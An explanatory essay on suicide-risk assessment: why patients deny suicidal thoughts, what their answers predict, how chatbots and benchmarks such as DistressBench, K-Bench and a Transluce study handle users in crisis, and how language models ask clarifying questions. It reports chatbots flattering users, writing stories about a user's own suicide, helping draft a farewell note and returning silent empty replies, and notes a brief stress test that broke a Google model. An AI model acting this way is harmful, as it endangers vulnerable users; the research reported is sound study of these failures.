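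The researchers who rated the patients' anxiety knew that all of them had died, and anxiety is common on psychiatric wards anyway. Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* found anxiety or agitation in the records of most of 157 patients who had died by suicide, but it also had no comparison group of patients who survived.

Without a matched comparison group, which Busch and her colleagues acknowledge they needed, nobody can work out how much a denial should worry a doctor. If 90% of similar patients who survived had also denied suicidal thoughts, the likelihood ratio of a denial would be 0.78 ÷ 0.90, or 0.87, and a denial would be slightly reassuring. If only half had, the ratio would be 1.56, and a denial would be a warning sign.

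### How much an answer changes the risk

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies that included both people who died by suicide and people who did not. Suicidal ideation is the clinical term for suicidal thoughts. The studies covered about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Of those who died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed (the sensitivity). Of those who did not, 86% had expressed none (the specificity). In the studies that followed people over time, 1.7% of those who expressed suicidal thoughts died by suicide over an average of about nine years (the positive predictive value).

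These figures give a likelihood ratio of 2.9 (0.41 ÷ 0.14) for a "yes" and 0.69 (0.59 ÷ 0.86) for a "no". A patient's risk of suicide also depends on the base rate. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) cites a suicide rate of 48 per 100,000 among patients of British mental health services. If doctors asked 100,000 such patients about suicidal thoughts, the results would be roughly as follows.

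| Answer | Die by suicide | Do not | Risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 20 | 13,993 | 140 |
| "No" | 28 | 85,959 | 33 |
| Everyone | 48 | 99,952 | 48 |

A "yes" to a question about suicidal thoughts almost triples the estimated risk of suicide, but only about one in 710 people who give that answer will die by suicide. A "no" lowers the risk by about a third, yet more than half of the deaths are among people who said no. In a group with a much higher base rate of 1%, a "yes" would raise the risk to 2.9% and a "no" would lower it to 0.7%.

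In this example, 99.97% of patients who deny suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. This percentage is the negative predictive value of suicidal thoughts, and it is extremely high, not extremely low as Hayward and colleagues say. But the patients' answers add very little, because without asking, a doctor would already know that 99.95% of all the patients would not die by suicide.

The calculation is rough, partly because many of the studies followed people for years and their estimates of sensitivity ranged from 0% to 97%. Among psychiatric patients, sensitivity averaged 46% and specificity 81%, which would change the risks in the table to about 116 per 100,000 after a "yes" and 32 after a "no". In other settings, such as general practice and the army, sensitivity was only 22% and specificity was 96%. Fewer people say yes there, and a "yes" is more informative, with a likelihood ratio of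 about 5.5, but a "no" is even less reassuring than among psychiatric patients.

Hayward and colleagues also studied 1,000 referrals to a psychiatric service in Scotland. They recorded thoughts of suicide, or of wanting to be dead, in 76.4% of emergency patients and 33.4% of the others. They conclude that these thoughts were only very weakly associated with suicide, but their data cannot show this because only two people died by suicide out of 3,045 referrals during the study period, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.29 to 126. The study better supports the practical point that suicidal thoughts were so common that a service admitting everyone who reported them would have to admit about half of the people referred.

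They add that Americans aged 18 to 25 are much more likely than those over 65 to report seriously considering suicide (6% against 1.6%), even though men over 75 have some of the highest suicide rates. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between Kerala and Bihar, because an old man who reports suicidal thoughts may still be in much more danger than one who does not.

All these studies check people's answers against whether they later died by suicide. Death is a clear criterion, but the doctor asked about suicidal thoughts. A man who truthfully says he has them and lives another 40 years counts as a false positive, even though he may have badly needed help. McHugh and colleagues therefore think doctors should keep asking, because a patient who reports suicidal thoughts is communicating how distressed he is, even if his answer is a poor predictor of suicide.

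### Three explanations for a "no"

A patient who denies suicidal thoughts and later dies by suicide may have been hiding them, as her doctor may assume. She may also have had no such thoughts when the doctor asked, or the question may not have matched the thoughts she had.

In the studies McHugh and colleagues reviewed, researchers usually recorded suicidal thoughts only at the start of a long follow-up, so McHugh and colleagues think the thoughts often arose later. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* provides some direct evidence of this. It used the records of an American health system to find patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a depression questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. Of the 42 patients identified, 26 agreed to an interview. Many said they had not been having suicidal thoughts when they filled in the questionnaire.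 About a third had been drinking at the time of the attempt, and several described attempts they had not planned at all.

Some of these patients may have found it easier to tell the interviewer that the thoughts came later than to admit hiding them. But the paper also cites a study of people who attempted suicide within a week of completing the same questionnaire. Only a quarter of those attempts were by people who had reported no suicidal thoughts, whereas 59% of the people who died in McHugh's much longer studies had expressed none. The comparison is loose because attempts and deaths are different outcomes, but the difference is what we would expect if many people's thoughts began after the assessment.

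A question can also miss thoughts that a person is willing to report. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, asked 1,570 people in an online survey whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. Of the 332 who said no, 46 (14%) then reported having thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves. Another 127 (38%) reported only passive thoughts, such as wishing they were dead or could disappear. They disclosed these thoughts in the same anonymous survey, so most were probably not trying to hide anything.

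Some of them may have answered both questions correctly, since a person who once thought "maybe I should" can reasonably say that she never considered it seriously. The first question also worked better than these percentages suggest. Of the 1,175 people who reported active suicidal thoughts in the later items, only 46 (4%) had said no at the start. But the researchers had advertised for people with suicidal thoughts and asked about their whole lives, so the results show how wording can mislead, but not how often it explains a denial shortly before a death.

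Some of the interviewed patients had a similar problem with the depression questionnaire. It asked about the past two weeks, but some answered according to how they felt in the doctor's office. One man said he never felt suicidal for days at a time, because he acted as soon as he felt that way. He said he would have answered yes if someone had asked whether he felt emotionally overwhelmed.

Concealment is hard to prove, because a researcher needs to know what the patient was thinking. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* (2025) avoids part of this problem by examining answers about the past. In more than 23,000 visits to a children's hospital, it found 74 instances in which a patient denied ever having attempted suicide after reporting an attempt on an earlier visit. Thoughts that arose later cannot explain these denials, because the patients were asked about past events. A few of these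 patients may have been correcting the record, however. In Millner's survey, about 11% of people who said they had attempted suicide described something that did not meet the researchers' definition, for instance because they had stopped beforehand.

People may also give different answers on a screen and in conversation. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts can pass within a day, so some of these denials may have been true. But Obegi, a researcher who found the same pattern in several studies, says "the problem is us" and thinks something goes wrong in the conversation.

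In many cases, no one asks patients about suicidal thoughts. *Documentation of suicidality in connection with specialised healthcare for physical conditions* (Sellin, Waern and colleagues, 2025) covers the records of 468 people in Sweden who had died by suicide and had received specialist care for a physical illness. In the last month of their lives, 168 saw a hospital doctor about their physical health, but the doctors recorded an assessment of suicide risk for only 29 of them (17%). Doctors may have asked others without writing it down. But a hospital that mistakes a missing assessment for a denial could blame patients for hiding thoughts that nobody asked them about.

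Busch's records cannot show which explanation fits each of the 39 denials. The difference matters to a doctor because a better question might help a patient whose suicidal thoughts the first one missed, but it will not reveal thoughts that have not begun. Only asking again later, or making it easy for the patient to get in touch, could help with those.

### Why people hide suicidal thoughts

Hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist seems fairly common. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites a study in which 31% of therapy patients said they had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *It is never okay to talk about suicide*, asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden such thoughts, and 70% mentioned fear. According to *When the clinician becomes the manager*, they feared practical consequences outside therapy,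 mainly being hospitalized against their will.

Patients in the American interviews had similar fears. One imagined that his therapist would call his wife, or that someone would put him in handcuffs. Another had told someone about her suicidal thoughts before, and felt worse when people panicked and began to watch her closely. Others were embarrassed, or didn't want a record that made them look crazy. One woman expected her doctors to blame everything on her drinking and offer no help. Another wanted her doctors to feel that the treatment was working, even though it wasn't. One patient found it hard to put feelings into words, especially when anxious, so avoided the subject.

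These studies depend on people who were willing to tell a researcher what they had hidden from a doctor. Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026), in *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, tried to avoid this problem by analysing popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors. Of the 90 videos that gave a reason, 34% presented honesty as leading to punishment, especially time in hospital, and 31% were about managing other people's feelings or impressions. Only four videos (4%) were about feeling like a burden. The exact percentages mean little, because people watch popular videos partly for entertainment, and these covered mental health problems in general as well as suicidal thoughts. But fear of hospital came up repeatedly in essays for researchers, in interviews and in videos made for strangers, which is more persuasive.

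A patient who conceals suicidal thoughts may understand her situation well. If an earlier stay in hospital made her worse, she has a reason to answer "no" to avoid another. But she can be wrong about the consequences. Hayward and colleagues say that the British health service does not admit the great majority of people who report suicidal thoughts, so a patient there may be keeping quiet to avoid an admission that probably would not have happened. The American patients may have had more to fear, and one was still paying for the ambulance that took him to hospital.

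### What might help people answer honestly

Doctors can start with how they word the question. In video recordings of British psychiatric appointments, McCabe, Sterno and colleagues (2017), in *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, found 83 questions about suicidal thoughts, all yes-or-no questions. Psychiatrists phrased 75% of them in a way that invited a "no", such as "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" The rest invited a "yes", such as "do you become suicidal".

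| Phrasing | "No" | "Yes" | A longer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invites a "no" (62 questions) | 41 (66%) | 6 (10%) | 15 (24%) |
| Invites a "yes" (21 questions) | 9 (43%) | 8 (38%) | 4 (19%) |

McCabe and colleagues conclude that phrasing pushes patients towards "no" but not towards "yes". The second claim is hard to reconcile with their own counts, since "yes" was almost four times as common after questions that invited it. The study also cannot show which answers were true. The psychiatrists chose their own wording, so they may have used the negative form with patients who seemed well, although the researchers found no significant sign of this. They cite a randomised trial on a less sensitive subject that gives firmer evidence that wording matters. Doctors who asked whether patients had "some" other concerns found significantly more than doctors who asked whether they had "any".

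How psychiatrists responded to patients' answers may matter just as much. After a "no", they moved on. When patients gave a longer account, which usually suggested mixed feelings, the psychiatrists tended to press them for a yes or a no. One patient cried as she said she would sometimes like it all to stop. Her psychiatrist kept rephrasing the question, and moved on after she confirmed that she had never done anything to harm herself. To learn what she needed, the psychiatrist could have asked her to say more about what she wanted to stop.

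More specific questions can also reduce misunderstandings. When Millner and colleagues defined a suicide attempt and offered several related options, the share of people who wrongly reported an attempt fell from 10.7% to 4.8%. Detailed questions may lead more people to report milder or passing thoughts, which would make the answers worse at predicting suicide. That is a poor reason to avoid such questions if the purpose is to find people who need help.

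The interviewed patients put more emphasis on how doctors respond. They wanted doctors to listen before judging, show that they cared and not overreact. These suggestions are plausible, but they are the patients' opinions about what would have helped, and no one tested whether patients were more honest with doctors who behaved this way.

The same is true of the suggestion that patients should have more control over what happens next. Nearly half of Blanchard and Farber's clients said they would be more open if the threat of hospital were reduced. In his doctoral thesis on people who concealed suicidal thoughts, Blanchard concludes that therapists should explain clearly what would lead to a hospital stay and what else might happen. His sample under-represented men and minority clients, whose worries may be different.

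If a therapist explains that suicidal thoughts alone will not lead to a hospital stay, a client may be willing to talk about them. Clear rules about which answers lead to hospital could backfire by showing patients what to avoid saying, but patients who fear hospital already avoid those answers, and many probably hide far more than they need to. One interviewed patient wanted doctors to promise that everything would stay private. Doctors should not make that promise if they might have to break it, because a patient who finds out will have good reason to deny suicidal thoughts the next time.

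The patient may also prefer to tell someone else. McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues (2022) note in *Non-disclosing youth* that young people who disclose suicidal thoughts would rather tell friends and family than a mental health professional. Others may find it easier to tell a machine. A doctor can ask the patient whether she has been able to talk to anyone, and whether that person could come to the next appointment.

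### Does asking do harm?

Many professionals worry that asking patients about suicide could put the idea into their heads. HMP Global Learning Network reports that Jill Harkavy-Friedman, then head of research at the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told clinicians in 2019 that this does not happen. This is an expert's judgement, and testing it directly would require comparing similar people who were and were not asked. But the patients' accounts fit it. When they describe being harmed, they usually mean by how people reacted after they disclosed suicidal thoughts, such as by panicking or sending them to hospital.

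Hayward and colleagues suggest that hospital admission may increase the risk of suicide by making people feel trapped and humiliated. They cite a study in which former psychiatric inpatients had 44 times the usual risk. But doctors try to admit the patients they are most worried about, so this group would have a high risk even if admission helped. The suggestion may still be right for some patients, such as the woman who said that hospital had only made things worse for her.

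Asking can also do harm if the doctor relies too much on the answer. If staff relax their care of a frightened, agitated patient because she denies suicidal thoughts, she may be in more danger than if nobody had asked. Busch and colleagues suggest treating severe anxiety promptly, which they think could reduce the immediate risk of suicide. Their study did not test this, but the patient needs relief from the anxiety anyway, and a doctor can offer it whether or not she admits to suicidal thoughts.

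## Chatbot users who reveal distress only indirectly or only to the machine

A patient may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she does not mention to her therapist. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, did this for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* draws on nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations with the chatbot and on interviews with her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley.

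### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

Rottenberg told the people around her about some of her distress. In the autumn of 2024, while living with her parents and looking for work, she complained of anxiety and poor sleep. By Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. But according to Reiley, the therapist, her parents and her closest friend did not know she was suicidal.

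Rottenberg used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and told it that she was having suicidal thoughts. In the same log she asked for recipes, help with cover letters and names for a puppy. Her friend found the conversations on Rottenberg's laptop months after her death.

Unlike some patients who deny suicidal thoughts, Rottenberg knew what she was thinking and could put it into words. She hid it from her therapist and others but told a chatbot, so her silence in therapy was a poor guide to what she would say elsewhere.

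ChatGPT called Rottenberg brave for sharing her thoughts. It suggested talking to a therapist, asking a doctor about medication, and making a safety plan that listed friends' numbers and 988, the American crisis line. Most of this advice was sensible, but she already had a therapist, who didn't know about those thoughts. Asking what she had told her therapist might have been more useful than advising her to find one. Reiley says her daughter couldn't act on much of the plan, and it is unclear whether she ever contacted 988.

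Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her despair to the people around her and might still be alive. This is possible, but nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have told her friend or no one without it. Newspapers are also more likely to hear about conversations that ended in a death than about those that ended in a call for help. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that people have contacted Crisis Text Line, an American service, after learning about it from chatbots.

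### Is it easier to tell a machine?

*It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people are more willing to disclose things about themselves when they think they are talking to a machine. Participants talked to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that a computer controlled the interviewer and told others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosure and less concern with making a good impression, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

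The researchers varied what people believed about the interviewer, so the difference is good evidence that the belief mattered. They did not test whether people would admit to a computer suicidal thoughts they had denied to a doctor. The closest evidence is the study of people who reported suicidal thoughts on an app and then denied them by telephone.

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people feel they would be a burden to others, and that a chatbot is free, always available and "not judging". Patients who hide suicidal thoughts from doctors often fear what the doctor will do next, and a chatbot that can only reply removes that fear. This advantage may not last. In 2014, people who believed their interviewer was a computer could assume that nobody was listening, but companies now scan conversations for signs of distress. A user who learns this, or who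 gets an alarmed reply, may start to hold back.

### Counting explicit signs

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". NPR applies that rate to 900 million users and gets 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users, which would mean over 1.5 million people a week if the rate has stayed the same.

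The estimate counts only explicit signs, so it would miss a man who tells ChatGPT that he can't sleep and that his children would manage well without him. He may be in more danger than a user who writes openly about suicide. The estimate would also miss someone who uses ChatGPT only for recipes and hides her suicidal thoughts from it, as she does from everyone else. It may wrongly include people who are role-playing or testing what the chatbot will say.

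OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Comparing the two figures doesn't show how many people give only indirect signs, because the first is a share of users and the second a share of messages. A single user could send one such message in a week or two hundred. OpenAI warns that both estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

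### Noticing an indirect sign

To help the sleepless father, a chatbot would have to notice that his remark might be about suicide, ask him about it, and respond well to his answer. A chatbot can be good at one of these skills and poor at the others.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The researchers work at Scale AI, which produces data and tests for AI developers. Nineteen clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, some of which express distress openly and some only by implication. For each conversation, a clinician approved a list of things a good reply should do, about ten on average, and weighted them by importance. A panel of three language models, at least one of which was among the 25 tested, judged whether each reply did them.

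| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Direct the person to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Say that it is not a therapist | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

Models were fairly good at recognising a crisis, with exceptions. Replies from Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, satisfied only 20.2% of the weighted items on recognition.

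Clinicians agreed less about recognition than about anything else in the table. Some wanted the reply to name the person's distress, while others accepted a reply that showed understanding without naming it. The recognition score therefore partly measures whether a model's reply names the distress. A reply to the sleepless father that tactfully avoided naming his distress might lose marks with one clinician but not another.

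Other tests suggest that models handle indirect signs of distress less well than explicit ones. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes role plays that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. They did even worse on eating disorders, which people in the role plays sometimes described as dieting, discipline or fitness, terms that many people would approve of.

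### Asking about it

Nothing in the table measures how models ask questions, and this would be hard to measure with DistressBench. The users' messages are fixed in advance, so the next message cannot answer a good question from the model. The judges also score only the model's last reply, so a model gets no credit for a useful question it asked earlier and then dropped.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models, in 125 versions with different instructions and settings, on conversations with simulated patients who could answer. Another language model played the patient in 200 scenarios, which covered suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug or alcohol misuse, and included some people at no risk. Conversations lasted up to 20 turns, so a patient could reveal a danger gradually. The researchers scored "risk exploration" separately from clinical judgement.

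The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement but 79.9 for risk exploration, where scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. The best models found out what the danger was, how immediate it was, and what was making it worse or protecting the person. Weaker models left out essential questions, even though many of them scored well for supportive conversation. A person talking to one of these weaker models could feel understood without having to say how much danger she was in.

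Telling a model to behave like a therapist did not reliably help. In 61 comparisons, a therapeutic prompt raised the combined score for judgement and exploration 24 times and lowered it 37 times, although a few weak models improved a lot. Rottenberg used a different prompt, from Reddit, with an older model, but a chatbot set up like Harry will not necessarily ask the questions a therapist would.

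OpenAI found a similar weakness with MentalHealthBench, its own set of 1,215 synthetic conversations. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that models have improved but still struggle to ask for the right context and to judge urgency. OpenAI also chose the model that graded the responses, so it had some reason to be generous, which makes the admission more believable.

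Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. They warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned. One model is not enough to show that chatbots in general do this, but a user who discloses something very difficult and gets a closing remark in reply has little reason to bring it up again.

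### Acting well

Journalists covering DistressBench concentrated on whether models sent people to help. Nix (2026) says in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. UA.News reported that models recognised the distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of the test conversations.

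Rein and colleagues found that in 35.3% of the conversations where a model satisfied every item on recognition, it then missed at least one item about directing the person to help. A reply that gave a crisis line number but left out one safety step would count as a miss, so the figure doesn't measure how often models failed to offer any route to help. In a random sample of 200 such conversations, the model offered some route to human help at some point in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In 18%, the final reply offered no route.

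If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which they had fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%), and in about 6% the final reply offered none. Those are still serious failures, but "incomplete or generic advice" describes the 35% better than "no referral". The plan Harry gave Rottenberg was of this kind, since it included the right number but told her to find what she already had.

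Another weakness of the scores for acting is that longer replies did better. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words were probably useful, because a safety plan takes space, but a person in crisis may not read such a long reply.

It is also unclear whether the models' judgments of what makes a good reply match the clinicians'. The researchers showed models pairs of replies, one of which satisfied an item that the model had failed, and asked which was better to send. By weight, 85% of the lost marks were for items that a model could apply correctly when shown them but did not prefer in practice. Models often gave reasons for leaving out resources. Leaving them out may be a mistake, although patients who had hidden suicidal thoughts told researchers that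 they wanted doctors to listen first. Rein and colleagues leave the question to clinicians.

### Stories about the user's own death

A user can also reveal distress through a task she gives the chatbot. She might request a short story about a woman who ends her life, and base the character's job, town and brother on her own.

In August 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. It used automated judges to score 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they encouraged people to seek human support much more often than older ones. But they would still write creatively about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user. In the few conversations where newer models helped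 someone prepare for death, the help also tended to be with writing, such as a farewell note.

Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that "models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task". The same article reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in one reply, so that a model may urge a user to get support and then write what she asked for. A model that does this has presumably detected a problem but still responds badly, so better detection alone would not fix the failure.

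Transluce treats creative writing about the user's own suicide as a grey area, which seems right. Writing about death can help people cope with the thought of it, and many novelists write about it professionally. The test measures how often models agree to such requests, not how often agreeing hurts anyone. It also doesn't distinguish a model that asked about the brother before writing from one that started writing immediately.

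### What simulated users leave out

These researchers wrote the simulated users themselves, so they know which ones are suicidal, which gives them an advantage over the researchers who studied denials on psychiatric wards. But the simulated users show only the signs the researchers thought of. A real person who is hiding something may show other signs, or none.

Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using anonymised patterns from real conversations, which OpenAI and Anthropic supplied. K-Bench compared its simulated patients' language with 50 real conversations between people and an AI called Amanda, and found substantial overlap. However, all 50 conversations were with people at no risk, because the original studies had excluded users at risk. The comparison therefore shows that the simulated patients talk realistically when they are not at risk, but not whether the simulated suicidal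 patients talk like real suicidal people.

The conversations in DistressBench are also short. Nearly all the longer ones have exactly three messages from the user, while Rottenberg talked to Harry for months. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make one Google model fail over about 40 exchanges and succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts. The model most often failed by flattering or simply agreeing with the user. Ordinary users would probably see this less often, since they aren't trying to cause it, but three messages are too few to show it at all.

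None of these tests measured whether anyone got help. Vowels and colleagues say that K-Bench scores how well a conversation fits their criteria, and that finding out whether people seek help or feel better would require following real users.

### The cost of false alarms

Every user in DistressBench is in distress, so the benchmark can't penalize a model for alarming people who are fine, even if the model treats every user as suicidal. K-Bench and MentalHealthBench include people who are not in crisis, so they can show when a model overreacts. More than half of the conversations in MentalHealthBench are about less acute concerns.

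Very few real users are at risk. OpenAI's estimate is 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in a million. Suppose a detector flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will find 1,350 people at risk and flag 9,985 others, so about seven out of eight flags will be wrong. If the company makes the detector more sensitive to indirect signs, it might flag 95% of those at risk and 5% of everyone else. It would then find 75 more people at risk but raise about 40,000 more false alarms.

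These accuracy figures are invented, but the problem is real, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the people at risk. Clinicians cannot supply a perfect standard for the detector either, since pairs of them rating the severity of suicide risk in the same K-Bench conversation gave the same rating only 65.7% of the time.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on how the chatbot responds. If a novelist is writing a scene about suicide and the chatbot asks whether any of the story is about her, she loses a few seconds. If it refuses to write the scene, she loses an afternoon's work and may conclude that she can't raise the subject. Alerting her family or the police would be far worse. A company that wants to act on weak signs can therefore accept many more mistaken questions than mistaken refusals, so it matters that models differ most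 in whether they ask.

Some systems return an empty reply when a user may be in crisis. In DistressBench, one model did this in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that checks only whether a model avoids harmful content would count each empty reply as a success, even though it would give a user who couldn't face telling a person a reason to stop telling anyone.

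## Language models that interview users about what they want

A defender of asking could blame many of the failures in the earlier sections on badly worded questions. When a psychiatrist asks, "You don't have thoughts of harming yourself?" and the patient agrees, we learn little about what the patient might have told a better interviewer. On this view, people who can't name what they need can still reveal a great deal about it if someone asks them well. Reference librarians have worked this way for decades, and researchers are now trying to get language models to do the same.

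### What people ask a librarian for

For *Question-Negotiation and Information-Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1967) interviewed specialist librarians, some at research organisations such as Bell Laboratories, to learn how they find out what someone is looking for when that person cannot describe it precisely.

Taylor distinguishes four levels of need. Suppose the retired teacher has stopped enjoying her evenings at home. At first she has only a vague dissatisfaction that she probably couldn't put into words (the visceral need). Later she could give a rambling account of programmes that have become hard to follow (the conscious need). With more thought she could say clearly that she hears people talking on television but can't make out the words (the formalised need). Then she goes to a shop and asks which television has the loudest speakers, recasting her need to fit what she thinks a shop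 can supply (the compromised need). A shop assistant who answers correctly may sell her a loud television that doesn't help.

The librarians were suspicious of first requests and tried to find the need behind them. A request for a copy of *Aviation Week* led to research for a company proposal on commercial aviation. Someone who wanted to check whether a certain place existed turned out to need information on rat repellents. Taylor says people often cannot define what they want but can discuss why they need it, and most of the librarians thought it critical to find out why. One of them said a written request doesn't help, because the librarian gets no feedback from it.

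A librarian who asks why someone is asking a question wants to know what they plan to do with the answer, and the person usually has that plan in mind. This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people are poor at explaining their choices, because the shoppers in their study had no way of noticing that the items' position had influenced them.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, explain why first requests often mislead. People look for information because they have noticed a gap in what they know, and that same gap usually keeps them from specifying what would fill it. Search systems of the time looked for the document that best matched the request, so they treated a description of the gap as a description of the ideal answer. Belkin and colleagues proposed asking people to describe their problem instead. They interviewed 35 users and judged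 that ordinary matching would suit only two.

The case for better questions is strong for people like these, who know a lot about their problem and little about the solution, but weaker for everyone else. Taylor's evidence comes from librarians describing their own skill, and he did not measure how often their searches helped. The people they served were highly motivated and had some idea of what would count as an answer. They had also noticed that they lacked something and asked a librarian for help. A person who feels fine after two weeks of too little sleep would have no reason to ask.

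### How a model can choose its next question

A librarian chooses the next question by experience. A computer can choose one by calculation:

1. List the things the user might need, and give each a probability.
2. For each possible question, estimate how likely each answer would be if each hypothesis were true.
3. Work out how much uncertainty each answer would leave.
4. Ask the question that should leave the least uncertainty on average, update the probabilities, and start again.

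Suppose the teacher asks a chatbot which television has the loudest speakers. The model assigns probabilities to three explanations: her hearing has declined (40%), the television is faulty or badly set up (40%), or the room is noisy (20%). These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Question | "Yes" if her hearing has declined | "Yes" otherwise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you have trouble with your hearing?" | 20% | 10% | 0.01 bits |
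| "Do you also miss words on the telephone?" | 80% | 10% | 0.39 bits |

Uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which means multiplying each hypothesis's probability by its base-2 logarithm, adding the results and reversing the sign. The model starts with 1.52 bits of uncertainty.

There is a 38% chance that the teacher will say she misses words on the telephone. If she says yes, the probability that her hearing has declined rises to 84%, and 0.77 bits of uncertainty remain. If she says no, the probability falls to 13%, and 1.35 bits remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.38 × 0.77 + 0.62 × 1.35, or 1.13 bits, so the question should remove about 0.39 bits.

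Asking her directly whether she has trouble hearing should remove almost no uncertainty, because most people say no whether or not they need a hearing aid, as they did at the invented clinic. Asking for the faintest sound she can hear, in decibels, would be very informative if she knew the answer. But she would say "I don't know" whatever the cause of her trouble, so the question's expected information gain is zero.

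The calculation depends on the list of hypotheses. If the teacher turns up the sound because the house has felt empty since her husband died, none of the three explanations is right, and the model may become confident in a wrong one. "What are your evenings like?" is much harder to score, but her answer could add the missing explanation. The number of bits also doesn't measure what is at stake. Distinguishing between two faults with the same repair provides information but doesn't help her. A small chance of something urgent may justify asking a question that will probably prove unnecessary.

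### From simple prompts to trained questioners

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) set out GATE, a general framework in which a language model asks users questions in ordinary language and infers what they want from the answers. Researchers had already studied clarifying questions in search and conversational systems, but a language model can ask questions that nobody wrote in advance. The paper presents early evidence that these interviews sometimes capture people's preferences more accurately, and with less effort, than learning from labelled examples or a user-written prompt.

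GATE simply prompted the model to ask questions. It did not calculate which question would be most informative, and the paper leaves explicit measures of uncertainty to future work.

Later researchers have taken up that suggestion in several ways. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) review systems that estimate in advance how useful an answer would be, and others that use a measure of uncertainty to decide when to interrupt the user. Some adapt their questions to each user, partly to save them effort. Vijayvargiya and colleagues instead study which questions are worth asking a typical user.

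### Which questions help to fix software

Researchers studied requests to fix or change software because automatic tests can show whether the result works. Starting with 500 real requests, they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write versions with some information missing. They then gave the requests to a coding agent, a language model that can edit and run programs. The agent succeeded on 23.7% of a sample of 700 incomplete versions, compared with 43.8% when it had the full requests.

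Information about what had gone wrong, such as an error message, seemed to help the agent most, followed by advice about how to write the fix, and then descriptions of what the software should do instead. This ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the information people most often leave out is not the information that helps most, but their figures are inconsistent. In the text, 65% of a set of poorly specified requests did not describe the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but a table reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, and the argument largely fails.

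Users also have to be able to answer the questions. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full request contained the answer and the shortened one did not, with GPT-5 as the judge. Answerable questions tended to be about something small and specific that the user could see, copy or do, such as "Which Python version?" Unanswerable ones were often about the program's inner workings.

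One request was about unwanted spaces in a PDF. GPT-5 asked for, among other things, an intermediate file and whether the spaces were explicit in that file or added by the typesetting program. CLARITI, a much smaller model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask relevant and answerable questions, asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. Most people who have noticed a stray space could take a screenshot of it.

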